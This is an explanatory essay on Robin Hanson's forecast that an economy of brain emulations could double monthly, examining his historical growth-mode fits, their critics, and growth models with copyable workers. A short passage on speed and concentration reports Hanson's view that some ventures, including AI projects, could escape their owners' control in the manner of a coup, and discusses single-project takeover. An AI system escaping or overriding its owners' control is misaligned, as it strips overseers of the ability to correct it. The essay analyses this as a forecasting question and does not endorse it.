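# Hanson's forecast of a brain-emulation economy that doubles every month, and what it implies for correcting mistakes

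## What the forecast says

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future in which software copies of human brains do almost all the work. The book's best-known estimate is that this future economy might double about once a month, while today's world economy takes around 15 years. Growth at that pace might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

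Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He turned to economics after earning degrees in physics and philosophy and working for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. In Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview, he traced the book to a paper he wrote over his first Christmas vacation as a doctoral student in 1993. The book was published in June 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections followed in June 2018. He has continued to discuss the scenario since, including in *The Age of EM*, a 2026 recording from a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

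### What an em is

An em, short for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain, and so behaves like that person. Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could study the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or could write an emulator that makes the new computer imitate the old one, then copy the program over without understanding it. Making an em would be like the second method, with a brain in place of the old program.

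Emulating a brain would require three technologies. The first is a scan fine enough to record the brain's cells, their types and their connections. The second is a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. The third is computers cheap enough to run all those models together. In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American's blog network, Hanson said that none of the three was good enough yet, but that all probably would be within roughly a century. He argued that engineers would have to explain how each type of cell handles its signals, but not how the cells together produce thought.

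If the method worked, the em would remember being the human up to the moment of the scan. Given eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, real or virtual, it could hold a conversation or do the original person's job. It would also be a computer file that an operator could copy, pause, erase, or run faster or slower, and most of the book's economics follows from that.

A copy begins with exactly the memories and skills of the em it came from, then develops separately. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, which the Mormon Transhumanist Association's page on Robin Hanson dates to April 2017, Hanson described an em plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Every copy does one two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. That one remembers twenty years of two-hour working days, although the copies together spent more than 99% of their time plumbing. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs"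 and expects most ems at any given moment to be spurs.

An em that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much in hardware and energy, and Hanson thinks this proportion holds from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He puts the typical em at about 1,000 times human speed and gives his reasons in the podcast interview. Jobs and skills change about as often as the economy doubles, so an em gains by running fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling. The speed of light limits how fast an em can usefully run. At 1,000 times human speed, a human reaction time of a tenth of a second becomes a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. A much faster em would therefore notice delays when it talked to colleagues across its own city. The 1,000 figure also depends on the growth estimate. If the economy doubled every three months,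 a century-long career would fit into one doubling at about 400 times human speed.

### How fast "about monthly" is

An economy's doubling time is how long its output takes to double. Hanson has worded his estimate in several ways over the years. In an IEEE Spectrum article that Econlib quoted in 2008, eight years before his book *The Age of Em*, the doubling time falls to "somewhere from a week to a month". The book's introduction has the economy doubling "roughly every month or so, or even faster", and the next chapter, on past eras, has "every few weeks or months". The book's website gives "every few weeks". In talks and interviews he usually says monthly. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote "every few months or faster".

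These sound like one estimate in slightly different words. Compounding pulls them a long way apart, because each doubling multiplies everything that came before it:

| Doubling time | Output after one year, as a multiple of the start | Output after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (today, on Hanson's figure) | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Three months | 16 | 256 |
| One month | 4,096 | about 16.8 million |
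| Three weeks | about 170,000 | about 29 billion |

An economy that doubled every month would double twelve times in a year, which would take 180 years at today's pace. If it doubled every week, the fast end of the 2008 range, it would double 52 times in a year and become about 4.5 quadrillion times larger.

The figures in the 2008 passage also don't quite match. It says that growth would speed up by between 60- and 250-fold, but dividing 15 years by those numbers gives doubling times of three months and about three weeks, which are slower than "a week to a month" at both ends. The book's figures don't quite match either. It suggests that the economy might double another ten times within a year or two of reaching its new pace. That would multiply the economy by about 1,000 and require a doubling every five to ten weeks. Two full years of monthly doubling would make the economy some 16,000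 times larger than ten doublings would. So "monthly" is best read as the middle of a range from a few weeks to a few months. Even at the slow end, an economy would grow more in one year than today's does in half a century.

Hanson's baseline, an economy that doubles every 15 years, requires growth of about 4.7% a year. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes a passage that puts average world growth in the twentieth century at 2.8% a year, which doubles output every 25 years. Monthly doubling would be a 300-fold acceleration from that rate, compared with 180-fold from Hanson's baseline.

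### The rest of the picture

In the book, Hanson estimates that ems will arrive within roughly a century. The transition from the old pace of growth to the new one would be short. *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016) records his view that it could take just five years, and elsewhere he allows up to ten. His estimates of when it will start have varied more. The 2023 blog post places the transition in "the next few centuries", while his 2023 workshop talk *What If Cheap Emulations* places it within the next century.

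In the em era, which follows the transition, ems do most of the work. Billions of them, perhaps trillions, live in a few hot and very dense cities and mostly work in virtual offices. Hanson expects their wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of existing, because employers can always order another copy of a good worker. For an em, that cost covers computer hardware, energy, cooling, real estate and communication lines. According to the book's website, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of it. These poor ems would work half or more of their waking hours, but they would not suffer hunger or illness, since a pleasant virtual world costs almost nothing to supply.

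Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living by working, so they all have to retire at about the same time. But they own the capital when the era begins, and if the economy doubles every month, their investments double about as fast. Hanson expects humans as a group to get rich quickly and live comfortably, far from the em cities. He adds that people who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand.

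The era ends after a year or two. That is a short time for a retired human, but a typical em would experience one or two thousand years of subjective time. Hanson says he does not know what follows, but he mentions one possibility, another jump to an economy that doubles in hours.

### Speed and concentration

Hanson expects the whole economy to grow this fast, but he doubts there will be a single-project takeover, often called "foom", in which one AI system or team outgrows the rest of the world combined. Fast growth does not by itself concentrate power. If an economy consists of ten thousand firms that each double every month, then after a year output is 4,096 times larger and each firm's share is unchanged. Now add a project that starts at a millionth of the size of everything else and doubles twice a month. It gains one doubling a month on the rest, and after about 20 months it is as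 large as all of them together. Power becomes concentrated when one actor grows faster than everyone else, which could happen in a slow economy as well as in a fast one. In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson grants that a takeover is logically possible, but finds the idea of one small venture outgrowing the rest of the world far from all prior experience. The distinction matters for mistakes because he accepts that some ventures in a fast economy would escape their owners' control, in the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humans as a whole would still do well as long as each venture was a small part of the world.

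### A scenario with conditions

*The Age of Em* works out what would happen under three assumptions. The first is that ems become cheap before any other kind of AI can replace human workers wholesale. The second is that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, with many buyers and sellers. The third is that people can copy ems and change their speed, but can barely improve them. Brains are too complex and poorly understood for anyone to combine one person's musical skill with another's memories, so an em remains the same person apart from a limited set of tweaks.

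Hanson chose some of these conditions because he thinks they are likely and others because they keep the analysis simple. Economists usually use supply and demand as a first approximation, and in his talk Hanson described the result as the world to expect "if we did the least to avoid it". He thinks the scenario would still be recognizable under regulation. He told Future Thinkers that even if governments restricted the supply of ems until wages were ten times their market level, which would require intrusive worldwide monitoring, the outcome would still look much more like his scenario than like the present. But this example concerns wages rather than growth, and in the same interview he said that an economy with little regulation would probably grow faster. The monthly doubling therefore depends partly on light regulation, and the em economy could grow more slowly in a world that restricted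 copying.

When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson answered that the em scenario "may not happen" and that a scenario deserves a book if it has at least a one percent chance. He is more confident that growth will speed up, and he does not tie that forecast to ems. In TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, he wrote that he was "pretty sure" the world would change more in five years than in the previous three hundred once human-level AI of any kind was as cheap to rent as a human worker. The economy could then double "every few months or even faster". The growth forecast could therefore hold even if nobody ever scans a brain in enough detail to make an em.

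*The Age of Em* bases its doubling time on how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. It calls the results from the trend "clearly fantastic predictions" and says they rest on poorly understood regularities in "only a few data points".

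## The estimate from past growth speeds

One of the two calculations behind the monthly figure is eighteen years older than *The Age of Em* and does not involve ems. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted a curve to two million years of economic history and divided that history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate. He then measured how much faster each mode was than the one before it, and asked what would follow if the next jump were about as large.

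### Two curves through two million years

World product is the market value of everything the world's people produce in a year. Economists have direct estimates only for the last century or two, so Hanson used a long series that the economic historian Brad De Long had reconstructed from population figures. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so their number is a fair guide to how much they produced. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BC onward and replaced the earlier ones with two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 points, each giving world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

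Hanson's simplest model adds together several quantities that grow exponentially, each doubling at a fixed interval. The faster ones start out tiny, and total growth speeds up when one of them overtakes a slower one that started out large. With four quantities, the curve fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of the four, which doubles every 58 years and is the largest only from 1730 to 1903, is hard to interpret. Hanson thinks the model needs it because a plain sum can't otherwise produce a changeover as slow as the Industrial Revolution.

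To allow for slow changeovers, he replaced the sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists use for inputs that can partly stand in for each other:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y is the contribution of the new one, and a sets how sharply the new mode takes over from the old. When a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. When a is very large, the result is the larger of the two, so the economy switches at once. As a falls towards zero, the changeover slows without limit. Hanson combined three modes by putting one such formula inside another. This version has as many free parameters as the four-term sum, but its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Its average error is 1.7%.

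| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode | a at the changeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

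The top row tracks the largest animal brain in the fossil record, not an economy. Hanson added it as a guide to what came before human growth. The values of *a* can plausibly be explained by how each new economy interacted with the old one. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming pushed foraging out quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

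Hanson treats the 6.3-year doubling time in the bottom row as the pace that industry is heading for, in a transition that is only half finished. The world economy has never doubled that quickly. In his formula, the growth rate at any moment is a weighted average of the old and new rates. The weights are equal in 2020, when the formula puts the doubling time at about 12.5 years.

### From past jumps to a doubling time

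Hanson forecast the next doubling time by assuming that growth would speed up by the same factor as in one of the earlier jumps. The CES fit's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing by 246, the factor for the jump from foraging to farming, gives 1.3 weeks. Dividing by 144, the factor for the jump from farming to industry, gives 2.3 weeks. The jump from brains to foraging gives a result between these two. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of the final version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" a new doubling time "measured in days, not years".

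That is faster than doubling every month. Getting close to a month requires starting from the economy's actual doubling time today, which Hanson puts at 15 years. Dividing this by the same two speed-ups gives about three to five weeks.

The second division mixes two doubling times for industry. It starts from 15 years, but the 144 comes from comparing farming with a 6.3-year industrial mode. If industry doubles every 15 years, it is only about 61 times faster than farming, and a 61-fold speed-up from 15 years gives three months. A consistent calculation from the observed rate therefore gives about three weeks to three months. The same mixing may explain why the speed-ups and doubling times in Hanson's 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, don't match. Dividing 6.3 years instead of 15 by the article's 60- to 250-fold speed-ups gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, close to the week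 to a month that he stated.

| Starting doubling time | Speed-ups applied | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years, from the CES fit | 144 to 246 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years, with the CES fit's speed-ups | 144 to 246 | 3 to 5 weeks |
| 15 years, with the last speed-up recalculated | 61 to 246 | 3 to 13 weeks |
| 15 years, from the four-term sum | about 4 to 270 | 0.05 to 4 years |

The last row shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve. The four-term sum splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, one from a doubling time of 860 years to 58 and another from 58 to 15. If the next jump is like the smaller of these, the economy will double every four years. If it is like the arrival of farming, the doubling time will be 0.05 years, or under three weeks. Hanson announced the work in June 1998 in a mailing-list post called *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which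 gave a range of doubling times from one month to four years. He later preferred the CES fit, and his forecasts no longer included the slow end of that range.

His preference is reasonable, because the 58-year mode looks like something added to make the model fit rather than a real period of history. But the two curves fit the data almost equally well. Even the slower result would be a dramatic change, with growth of about 19% a year, though people would have 48 times as long to react to each doubling as they would if the economy doubled every month.

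### How long the era and the transition would last

Hanson estimates the length of the em era by counting doublings in earlier eras. World product doubled 8.9 times in the foraging era and 7.6 times in the farming era. The 2008 article gives ten doublings so far for industry and sixteen for brain growth. At one doubling a month, an era of eight to sixteen doublings would last eight to sixteen months, which Hanson's summary of the book rounds to "a year or two".

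The upper end of that phrase is doubtful, because two full years of monthly doubling would be 24 doublings, more than any mode in the table. If anything carries over from the past, it is the number of doublings, so the era's calendar length depends on the doubling time. The era would last four to eight months if the economy doubled every two weeks, and two to four years if it doubled every three months.

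Hanson also uses the count of doublings to estimate roughly when the industrial mode will end, assuming that it lasts for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. The four-term sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if brain growth is the earlier mode used. The CES fit gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and a different way of counting doublings changes these to 2067, 2075 or 2120. Three of these dates have passed without a new mode. Hanson accepts that his method predicts dates less well than speeds.

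Ege Erdil uses Hanson's counts to argue for a longer wait in *Phase transitions and AGI*, a Metaculus essay written for a forecasting contest. He reasons that a mode that has survived ten doublings has around a 10% chance of ending during the next one. That puts the median end of the industrial mode about seven doublings away. At Erdil's figure of 20 years per doubling, this is 140 years from now, well beyond Hanson's "within the next century".

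Hanson's simplest rule for transitions between growth modes is that each past transition took less time than the old economy needed to double. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so the next transition should take less than that. This is consistent with the five to ten years Hanson has given in talks and interviews.

The CES formula allows a more exact estimate. If the transition is defined as the time growth takes to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the new mode's pace, the formula gives about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry, which agrees with the "few millennia" and "few centuries" of the 2008 article. A monthly-doubling mode would make this climb in a little under six years if it took over as gradually as industry did (a = 0.094), or in less than three months if it took over as sharply as farming did (a = 2.4). A mode that doubled every three months would need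 about 17 years at industry's value of a, which would break Hanson's simple rule.

Hanson's worked example assumes a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as gradual as the one to industry. He supposes that the new mode first becomes visible in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6% over the previous rate (from, say, 4% to 4.24%). The year before, the effect is under 0.4%, too small to notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040. In the 2008 article's version, the economy is doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable change in growth, then grows perhaps a million-fold in the next two years.

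Hanson's figures for the length of the transition range from under five years to about a decade, and his formula allows anything from a few months upward. The length matters to his view of safety because he expects people to use the transition for testing. Erdil adds that earlier transitions came with less than half a doubling time of warning. On that pattern, signs of the next one would appear less than a decade before it.

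### Testing the method on the past

Hanson checked his curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. World product grew by a factor of 37 between 1900 and 2000. The four-term sum predicted 35. The CES version predicted only 22, mainly because it placed the arrival of full industrial growth around 2060 instead of 2020. But its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data.

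The Industrial Revolution was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the curves can follow a growth mode that has already begun. The forecast of monthly doubling concerns a mode that nobody has observed, so the fair comparison is with a forecast made before industry took off.

Suppose an economist in 1700 had known how fast brains grew and how fast the foraging and farming economies grew. Growth had sped up by factors of 152 and 246 in the two earlier transitions. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by those factors would have given a next doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years. The actual doubling time has since fallen to about 15 years, so the forecast would have been too fast by a factor of two and a half to four, though still far closer than a forecast of no change. The economist's forecast of the date would have been much less accurate. Assuming that farming would last for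 as many doublings as foraging did, the economist would have predicted that industry would arrive around AD 3200. If a forecast today of a one-month doubling time were too fast by the same factor, the actual doubling time would be two and a half to four months.

Growth since Hanson wrote is evidence against the 6.3-year figure. His CES formula implies an average doubling time of about 13 years for the first two decades of this century. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) puts the latest doubling of world product between 2000 and 2019, which is 19 years. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because De Long's series allows for better and more varied goods that ordinary statistics miss. A similar allowance would reduce the 19 years to about 16. Growth would still be slower than the formula requires, and it shows no sign of approaching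 the 12% a year that a 6.3-year doubling time means. This is a good reason to start from the observed 15 years, or something longer, and to set aside the forecasts of one or two weeks.

### How good the prehistoric numbers are

The table's doubling time for foraging, 224,000 years, relies on estimates of past populations. Roodman checked the sources of Hanson's two substituted figures and found problems with both. The estimate of ten thousand people two million years ago comes from genetic evidence of a bottleneck. It refers to the breeding population from which people today descend, which may be much smaller than the number then alive. The estimate of half a million comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman redid the multiplication and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss about it, Weiss readily assumed that the paper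 contained an error.

Hanson could not use the corrected figure, because it would put more people on Earth 750,000 years ago than the roughly four million alive when farming began. But the older estimates that he discarded give nearly the same doubling time as the one he used. They put the population at 125,000 in one million BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, a doubling about every 206,000 years. The errors that Roodman found therefore make less difference to the forecast than one might expect.

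The date chosen for the start of foraging could change the estimate a lot. Erdil points out that the foraging mode may go back only about 200,000 years, in which case its doubling time would be nearer 10,000 years. Farming economies would then have grown about 11 times as fast as foraging ones, instead of 246 times.

The farming era is also poorly documented. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the population and archaeological data for the last twelve thousand years and found most of it extremely unreliable. He traced one widely used set of estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. A commenter on a draft of the review noted that a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 would erase the apparent speed-up in growth after that date, and that the real errors could easily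 be larger.

Yet an error in farming's growth speed has little effect on Hanson's forecast. If farming grew more slowly than he thought, the jump from foraging to farming was smaller and the jump from farming to industry was larger by the same factor. The typical speed-up, which is the geometric mean of the two, stays the same. It depends only on the doubling times of foraging (224,000 years) and today's economy (15 years), and equals the square root of 224,000/15, or about 122. Dividing 15 years by 122 gives a next doubling time of about six weeks. If foraging's doubling time was instead 10,000 years, the typical speed-up falls to 26 and the forecast becomes seven months.

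The monthly figure depends heavily on how fast the human population grew before farming, the period researchers know least about. Estimates of recent growth are firmer, but they still depend on how researchers account for better goods. De Long's allowance for these multiplies growth between 1800 and 2000 by four, but he made no such allowance for earlier centuries. Roodman dropped it because product quality presumably improved between 800 and 1800 too, and nobody can say by how much.

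### Separate eras or one long acceleration

Hanson's method also assumes that history consists of separate modes with jumps between them. The main rival view is that growth has been speeding up all along. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this, in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In such a model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and if it continued, output would become infinite on a definite date.

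The predicted dates vary widely. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and got Friday, 13 November 2026. When Hanson fitted one to his own series, it reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, much larger than that of his sums of exponentials. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) gives 2052, give or take ten years.

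Roodman built a more careful version. In his model, growth depends on the size of the economy raised to a power, with depreciation and random shocks added at every moment. The shocks let him test the model by calculating how likely each observation is. His preferred estimate of the power is 0.55, which means that an economy twice as large grows about 46% faster. When he uses data since 10,000 BC, most observations fall near the middle of the range the model predicts. Projected forward, the economy in the model reaches infinite size in a median year of 2047.

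Roodman reads the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that will become important, such as limits on natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, output crashed to zero in one simulation. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

Hanson and Roodman both find that history points to a huge acceleration within decades or a century, but they differ on whether growth would then settle at a steady pace. In Hanson's account, growth jumps to a new pace and stays there for eight or more doublings, long enough for people and ems to get used to it. Under Roodman's growth law, growth keeps accelerating. If shocks and depreciation are ignored, an economy following that law would become infinite less than three months after it reached monthly doubling. Only physical limits could hold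 it at a steady pace. A settled em era of a year or two, with its own customs and institutions, therefore depends on Hanson being right that growth comes in separate modes.

Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. He thinks a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well. This supports the shape of Hanson's curve, but a single jump is no evidence that another will follow, and Garfinkel's findings gave him less reason to expect a future explosion in growth.

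Roodman's own tests also count against smooth acceleration. Growth was higher than his model predicted in the observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. In the online discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, Erdil argued that a smooth model would make these errors if the industrial era were a separate growth mode. His opponent replied that Hanson's curve follows the bends in the data mostly because it has eight adjustable parameters, though Erdil thought five would be enough.

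Erdil's opponent cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then by 2% a year until the early twentieth century. At 0.6% a year, an economy doubles in a little over a century, many times faster than a typical farming society, and this growth began long before there were factories. Erdil conceded that these figures favoured a smoother model and that the picture was less clear than he had thought.

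In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a writer who is evidently Roodman explained that such arguments are hard to settle because any curve can be said to fit the data unless the modeller specifies how far the data may stray from it, and why. He added that the data are so bad that we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from a verbal debate.

### What licenses the extrapolation

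Even if the past growth modes were real, the next jump need not resemble earlier ones. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objected that the whole case rests on "just two particular transitions in all of human history". He suspected that calling them phase shifts makes them sound like the products of a law. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate podcast about AI risk, pressed Hanson on what justifies the extrapolation. Hanson replied that his critics offer no other basis for estimating the rates.

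He had made a similar defence in 2008, writing that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see". Erdil gave Holtz much the same answer, saying that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, so any forecast needs some model of how often growth rates change.

This is a fair reply to someone who insists that growth will stay at its current rate, but it does not make the forecast precise. Two past speed-ups, by factors of 246 and 61, are very weak evidence about the size of a third. A standard 80% prediction interval, which assumes that the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, runs from a doubling time of about one day to about five years. Adding the jump from brain growth to foraging as a third case narrows the interval to between nine days and six and a half months, so much of the apparent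 precision comes from treating the size of animal brains as if it were an earlier economy.

*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, finds no very strong reason to expect a pattern in the timing or speed of growth modes, but if there is a pattern, it accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should base their forecasts on the long acceleration or on the slower growth of recent decades.

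An explanation of why growth speeds up would strengthen the estimate, and Hanson's paper sketches one. A faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Once possible, it starts in a small sector, which grows at its own pace and eventually dominates the rest. Hanson looked for something that had grown at an industrial pace inside the farming economy, and found scientific journals. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. He considered this weak evidence that the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists set industrial growth apart.

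If growth modes begin that way, the next one may already exist on a small scale. The fastest candidate Hanson could name in 2000 was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. That is much faster than the economy, but at least ten times slower than doubling every month. A threshold can explain why growth might jump again, but not how large the jump would be. To estimate that, Hanson needs to explain what would limit an em economy's growth, and the obvious first limit to consider is the supply of workers.

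## Why copied workers would speed up growth

A firm can double its stock of machines within a year or two by ordering more, but new skilled adults take about twenty years to raise and train. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500. He argued that the economy could grow vastly larger if factories could also make substitutes for people.

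In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson connects this shortage to his history of growth modes. Foragers could easily have more children, but new sources of food were hard to find. Farmers could increase their numbers and most of their tools, but good land was scarce. Industrial economies have enough land and can build machines quickly, but their supply of skilled labour grows slowly. In each era, adding more of everything except the scarce input brought diminishing gains, so growth depended mostly on better methods. Ems would end the present shortage because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

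### The brake on today's growth

Economists often describe an economy's output with the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^β L^(1−β)

Y is output per year, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent β is capital's share of income. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so β is about one third. If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output rises by only 26%. Doubling output through capital alone requires eight times as much capital, and each machine then yields a quarter as much as before.

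Wear and tear eventually stops this kind of growth. Suppose capital starts out worth three years of output, people reinvest a quarter of what they produce, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital grows by 3.3% in the first year, but output grows more slowly, so capital rises relative to output. Once capital is worth five years of output, the reinvested quarter only replaces what wears out. After that, only more workers or better technology can raise output. The long-run growth rate equals technology's growth rate divided by (1 − β), plus labour's growth rate. It doesn't depend on the savings rate, so a country that saves more gets richer but doesn't grow faster in the long run.

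### When factories can make the workers

Now suppose that every worker is an em, running on hardware that investors can buy. They divide their money between machines and em hardware so as to get the most output, which in this model means one third for machines and two thirds for ems. Doubling total capital then doubles both the machines and the workers, so output doubles too. The millionth unit of capital is as productive as the first, and growth no longer fades:

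growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant (A) times capital (K). Capital here includes the em hardware. The table uses this model with 5% depreciation a year and continuously compounded growth rates.

| Share of output reinvested | Total capital is worth | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
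|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years of output | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 100% | 3 years of output | 28% | 2.4 years |
| 100% | 4 months of output | 295% | 2.8 months |
| 100% | 6 weeks of output | about 830% | 1 month |
| 50% | 3 weeks of output | about 830% | 1 month |

Copying workers keeps growth from fading and lets higher saving raise the growth rate permanently, but the top row shows that copying alone does not make an economy grow faster than today's. If people reinvested everything, growth would reach about 28% a year and output would double in roughly two and a half years. Monthly doubling is a rate of about 830% a year, which requires each unit of capital to produce 25 times as much as in the second row.

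Even a competitive em economy could not reinvest everything. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware, and spending on energy and cooling adds no new capital. If ems earn two thirds of all income and spend half of their share on energy and cooling, at most two thirds of output is left to reinvest.

Cheaper em hardware would make capital more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a similar model, in which AI systems do the work of average American workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware for one such worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output reinvested. They estimate that hardware able to match the brain's computation costs about $15,000. At that price, reinvesting 20% of output is enough for 30% growth. Growth is proportional to s, so an economy that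 reinvested everything would grow five times as fast and double in about five and a half months. Even then, the hardware would have to cost about $1,300 for the economy to double every month.

The model becomes less plausible at that last step. If the economy doubled every month, all its machines, buildings and roads together would be worth about two weeks of output, compared with years of output today. The equation allows this because it assumes that adding workers to a machine always increases its output. But a furnace that already runs day and night can't produce much more, however cheap its operators are. Once equipment is running near its limit, growth depends on how fast it can produce more equipment, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates.

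Construction delays also matter more the faster the economy grows. If new capital takes a time T to start working, the machines that start work today were funded by the smaller economy that existed a time T earlier. Ignoring depreciation, the growth rate g satisfies g = s × a × e^(−gT), where a is output per unit of capital. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years only slightly reduce the growth their model predicts. But in an economy that doubles monthly, each month of delay doubles the output that each unit of capital must produce. A six-month delay would raise the requirement 64-fold, on top of the factor of 25.

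### Hanson's own model

Hanson announced a formal version of the argument in a mailing-list post, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In the 2001 version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the production function is:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

L now includes humans and machines intelligent enough to replace them. M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years.

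Before intelligent machines are worth buying, this economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once the machines do the work, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If customers insist on humans for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

Copying contributes less to this result than one might expect. With machine workers, the growth rate is:

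(technology growth + (α + γ) × rate at which computer prices fall) / (1 − α − β − γ)

If computer prices stopped falling, the economy would grow 4.3% a year, the same as before the machines arrived. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, the economy would double every 2.8 years. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from workers getting cheaper as fast as computers do. Hanson has since written that he expects hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than in the past, which weakens this part of the case.

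The model gives copying so little weight because its exponents add up to only 0.77. Doubling every input raises output by 71%, so diminishing returns still slow growth, though less than they did before workers could be copied. Hanson chose these values to be conservative. When he raises the exponents by 20%, and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same, the doubling time falls below six months. Raising them by 28% in the same way, to a total of 0.986, would bring it to one month. Near that total, small differences change the doubling time greatly, and economists can't measure returns to scale in an economy that doesn't exist. *Brain Emulation Economies* gives a reason to expect a total close to one, at least early on. Ems would have a lot of room to grow before land and raw materials ran short, and they would not depend on biological resources.

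In another version of the model, technology improves with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the exponent for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, and adding the difference to the exponent for machines, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating.

All versions assume that capital never wears out and that factories produce it instantly, so they can't show whether real factories could keep up. Hanson supported his results with an early projection from historical growth. It gave a median date of around 2025 for a shift to an economy that doubles every one to two years, but that shift has not happened.

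The 2001 model thus supports growth about ten times faster than today's, but doubling every month would require growth 180 times faster. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that making and retiring machine workers as needed could "double or quadruple growth rates", and he expected the rest of the speedup to come from cheaper computing and faster innovation in computers. By 2015 he argued that labour and capital growing together could be enough for an economy to double in a month or even a week.

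### Why wages fall towards the cost of hardware

Suppose an em costs $2 an hour to run and employers pay $10 an hour for its work. Whoever may copy that em can gain $8 an hour from each extra copy. Copies multiply, employers have more workers to choose from, and the wage falls until another copy is barely worth making. In Hanson's 2001 model, it settles at:

yearly wage = price of the hardware × (interest rate + yearly rate at which that price falls)

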